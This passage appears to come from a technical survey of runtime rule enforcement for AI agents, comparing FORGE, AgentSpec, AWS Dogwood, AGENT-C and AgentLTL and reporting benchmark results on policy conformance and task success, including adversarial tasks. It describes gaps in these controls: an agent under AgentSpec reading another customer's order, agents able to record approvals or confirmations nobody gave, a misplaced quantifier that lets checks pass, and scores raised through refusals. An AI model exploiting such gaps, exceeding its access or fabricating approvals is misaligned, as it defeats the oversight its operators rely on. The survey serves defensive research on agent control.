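In these two lines, Grant contains only the grants that are still in force. This also handles revocation, because each evaluation derives all authority afresh from the current grants. Two agents can't maintain each other's authority by delegating to each other, because Datalog derives only what follows from the given facts in finitely many steps.

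For a fixed set of rules, evaluation always finishes in time polynomial in the number of facts. But FORGE's rules decide whether to allow one proposed action, so they have no direct equivalent of "eventually". If a receipt is missing, for example, there is no proposed action to deny.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also translates an agent's trace into Datalog, but assigns probabilities to the initial facts. This could help if a company has to infer from an email whether a manager approved a payment.

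### Rules attached to one request

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, attaches rules to individual steps. As Kamath and colleagues describe it, a policy consists of triggers, predicates and enforcement policies that restrict which tools the agent may use. For the approver rule, the trigger would be a payment, and the predicate would test whether some manager with authority has approved it. This description has no quantifier over past events, so the code that evaluates the predicate would have to search for the manager.

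Amazon's cloud company AWS has a newer language, Dogwood, which adds conditions on the past to Cedar, its existing language for access rules. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood denies every request that no rule permits. One of AWS's examples allows an agent to transfer money to an account only if a balance lookup in the previous hour returned that account. In the notation used above:

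```
for every b:  always ( transfer(b) → once[0,1h] balance_response(b) )
```

The example compares an earlier event with the current request. The approver rule also has to compare two earlier events with each other, and nothing in the example shows how to carry a manager's name from one to the other. If the payment names its approver, every comparison is with the current request, so the example's form is enough to check the approval. Checking that the manager still has authority would still require a lookup or a condition that accounts for revocations.

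AWS explains that a Dogwood rule can use only the history of one session, so if a manager approves a payment elsewhere, the company has to bring that approval into the agent's session. InfoQ (2026) reports that the interpreter AWS published is meant for exploring and testing the language, not for production, and that users must make sure timestamps and events are trustworthy.

### AGENT-C on customer service tasks

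Kamath and colleagues tested AGENT-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They added 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. A second language model played the customer, and they repeated each experiment three times. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and *utility* is the share in which it also completed the task.

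| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5: conformance without AGENT-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5: utility, without → with | GPT-5: conformance without AGENT-C | GPT-5: utility, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary | 93.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 91.9% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Airline, ordinary | 70.0% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 71.3% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Shop, adversarial | 23.5% | – | 70.6% | – |
| Airline, adversarial | 47.1% | – | 78.4% | – |

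With AGENT-C, conformance was 100% in every row of the table. The paper's headline conformance figures rise from 77.4% to 100% for Claude and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. They match the averages over all 199 tasks, so they depend on the number of adversarial tasks. Headline utility rises from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Averaging the ordinary tasks in the table gives lower utilities, but they still rise by about three points, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

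Perfect conformance is unsurprising, because AGENT-C blocks any call that would break the formal rules. The gain in utility is more informative, because blocking could easily have prevented agents from finishing their tasks. The gain was larger for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, whose utility on the ordinary shop tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. The average ordinary task also took longer, at 480 seconds instead of 333.

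AgentSpec had 37.4% utility and 84.1% conformance on the same shop tasks with Qwen3-32B. In one adversarial task, run with Qwen3-14B, the agent under AgentSpec authenticated a customer and then tried to read somebody else's order. The rules correctly checked that a customer had been authenticated, but they didn't check that the order belonged to that customer. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so some of these failures may be due to how they wrote them.

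These experiments did not test the kind of match that the approver rule requires. The paper prints both customer service policies in full, and neither contains a rule in which an unnamed person or object must meet two separate conditions in the history. The closest is the rule about authenticating an order's owner, where a lookup supplies the owner.

Confirmations have a different weakness, which is that the agent records them itself. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called action_confirmed to record a customer's "yes", and the rules require a call to it before any change to an order. AGENT-C can therefore guarantee that the agent recorded a confirmation, but not that the customer gave one. Under the approver rule, an agent with such a tool could record an approval that nobody gave.

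They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formal rules from the English policy. With Qwen3-8B on the ordinary shop tasks, these rules matched the handwritten ones in conformance and utility. But one generated rule, which they consider correct, has a quantifier in the wrong place. It joins six Before predicates with "or", one for each tool that changes an order, and each requires an earlier lookup of the customer's details. A Before predicate is true if the agent never uses its tool, so the whole condition holds as long as the agent leaves at least one of the six tools unused, whatever it does with the other five. The test could not reveal this mistake if the rules for other tools cover the extra checks, as stated in the paper.

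### AgentLTL and FORGE in tests

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty. Six runs for each kind of procedure at each level made 360 runs per model and setting. The tools had neutral names and performed simple arithmetic, so a correct answer depended on calling them in the right way. The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that the trace satisfies.

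The first setting had no enforcement. In the second, *block-and-warn*, AgentLTL blocked a bad call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, *soft-block*, AgentLTL ended the run after repeated violations of the same constraint.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
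| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. Average compliance rose by about 0.09, but the share of correct answers rose by only 0.019. Three models scored lowest under soft-block, probably because a model can't recover from a mistake once its run has ended.

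The constraints in this benchmark contain no quantifiers. Their six layers check for particular tools, arguments, orders and numbers of calls, all taken from a correct sample run. The results therefore show how models react to blocked calls, but not whether substitution is fast enough for rules like the approver rule.

A separate experiment did use a quantifier. Models answered questions about program code, and every name in an answer had to occur in the result of some tool call. The "there exists" in this rule has only one condition, so checking it doesn't require matching two events. An answer that mentions no names satisfies the rule automatically. Elkoussy and Perez found that asking the models to use only retrieved evidence improved their scores on this rule, but most of the gain for the two larger models came from refusals.

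Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, FORGE was about as secure as an existing information-flow tracking method, and agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE. They also tested it on authorization workflows with several agents, which are closer to the approver rule than the other experiments here. According to results cited in *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the earlier version, PCAS, raised compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs it monitored.

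A benchmark for mixed quantifiers could use pairs of traces like the two that AGENT-C cannot distinguish without a lookup. The traces in each pair would contain the same grants and approvals and differ only in which account each payment comes from.
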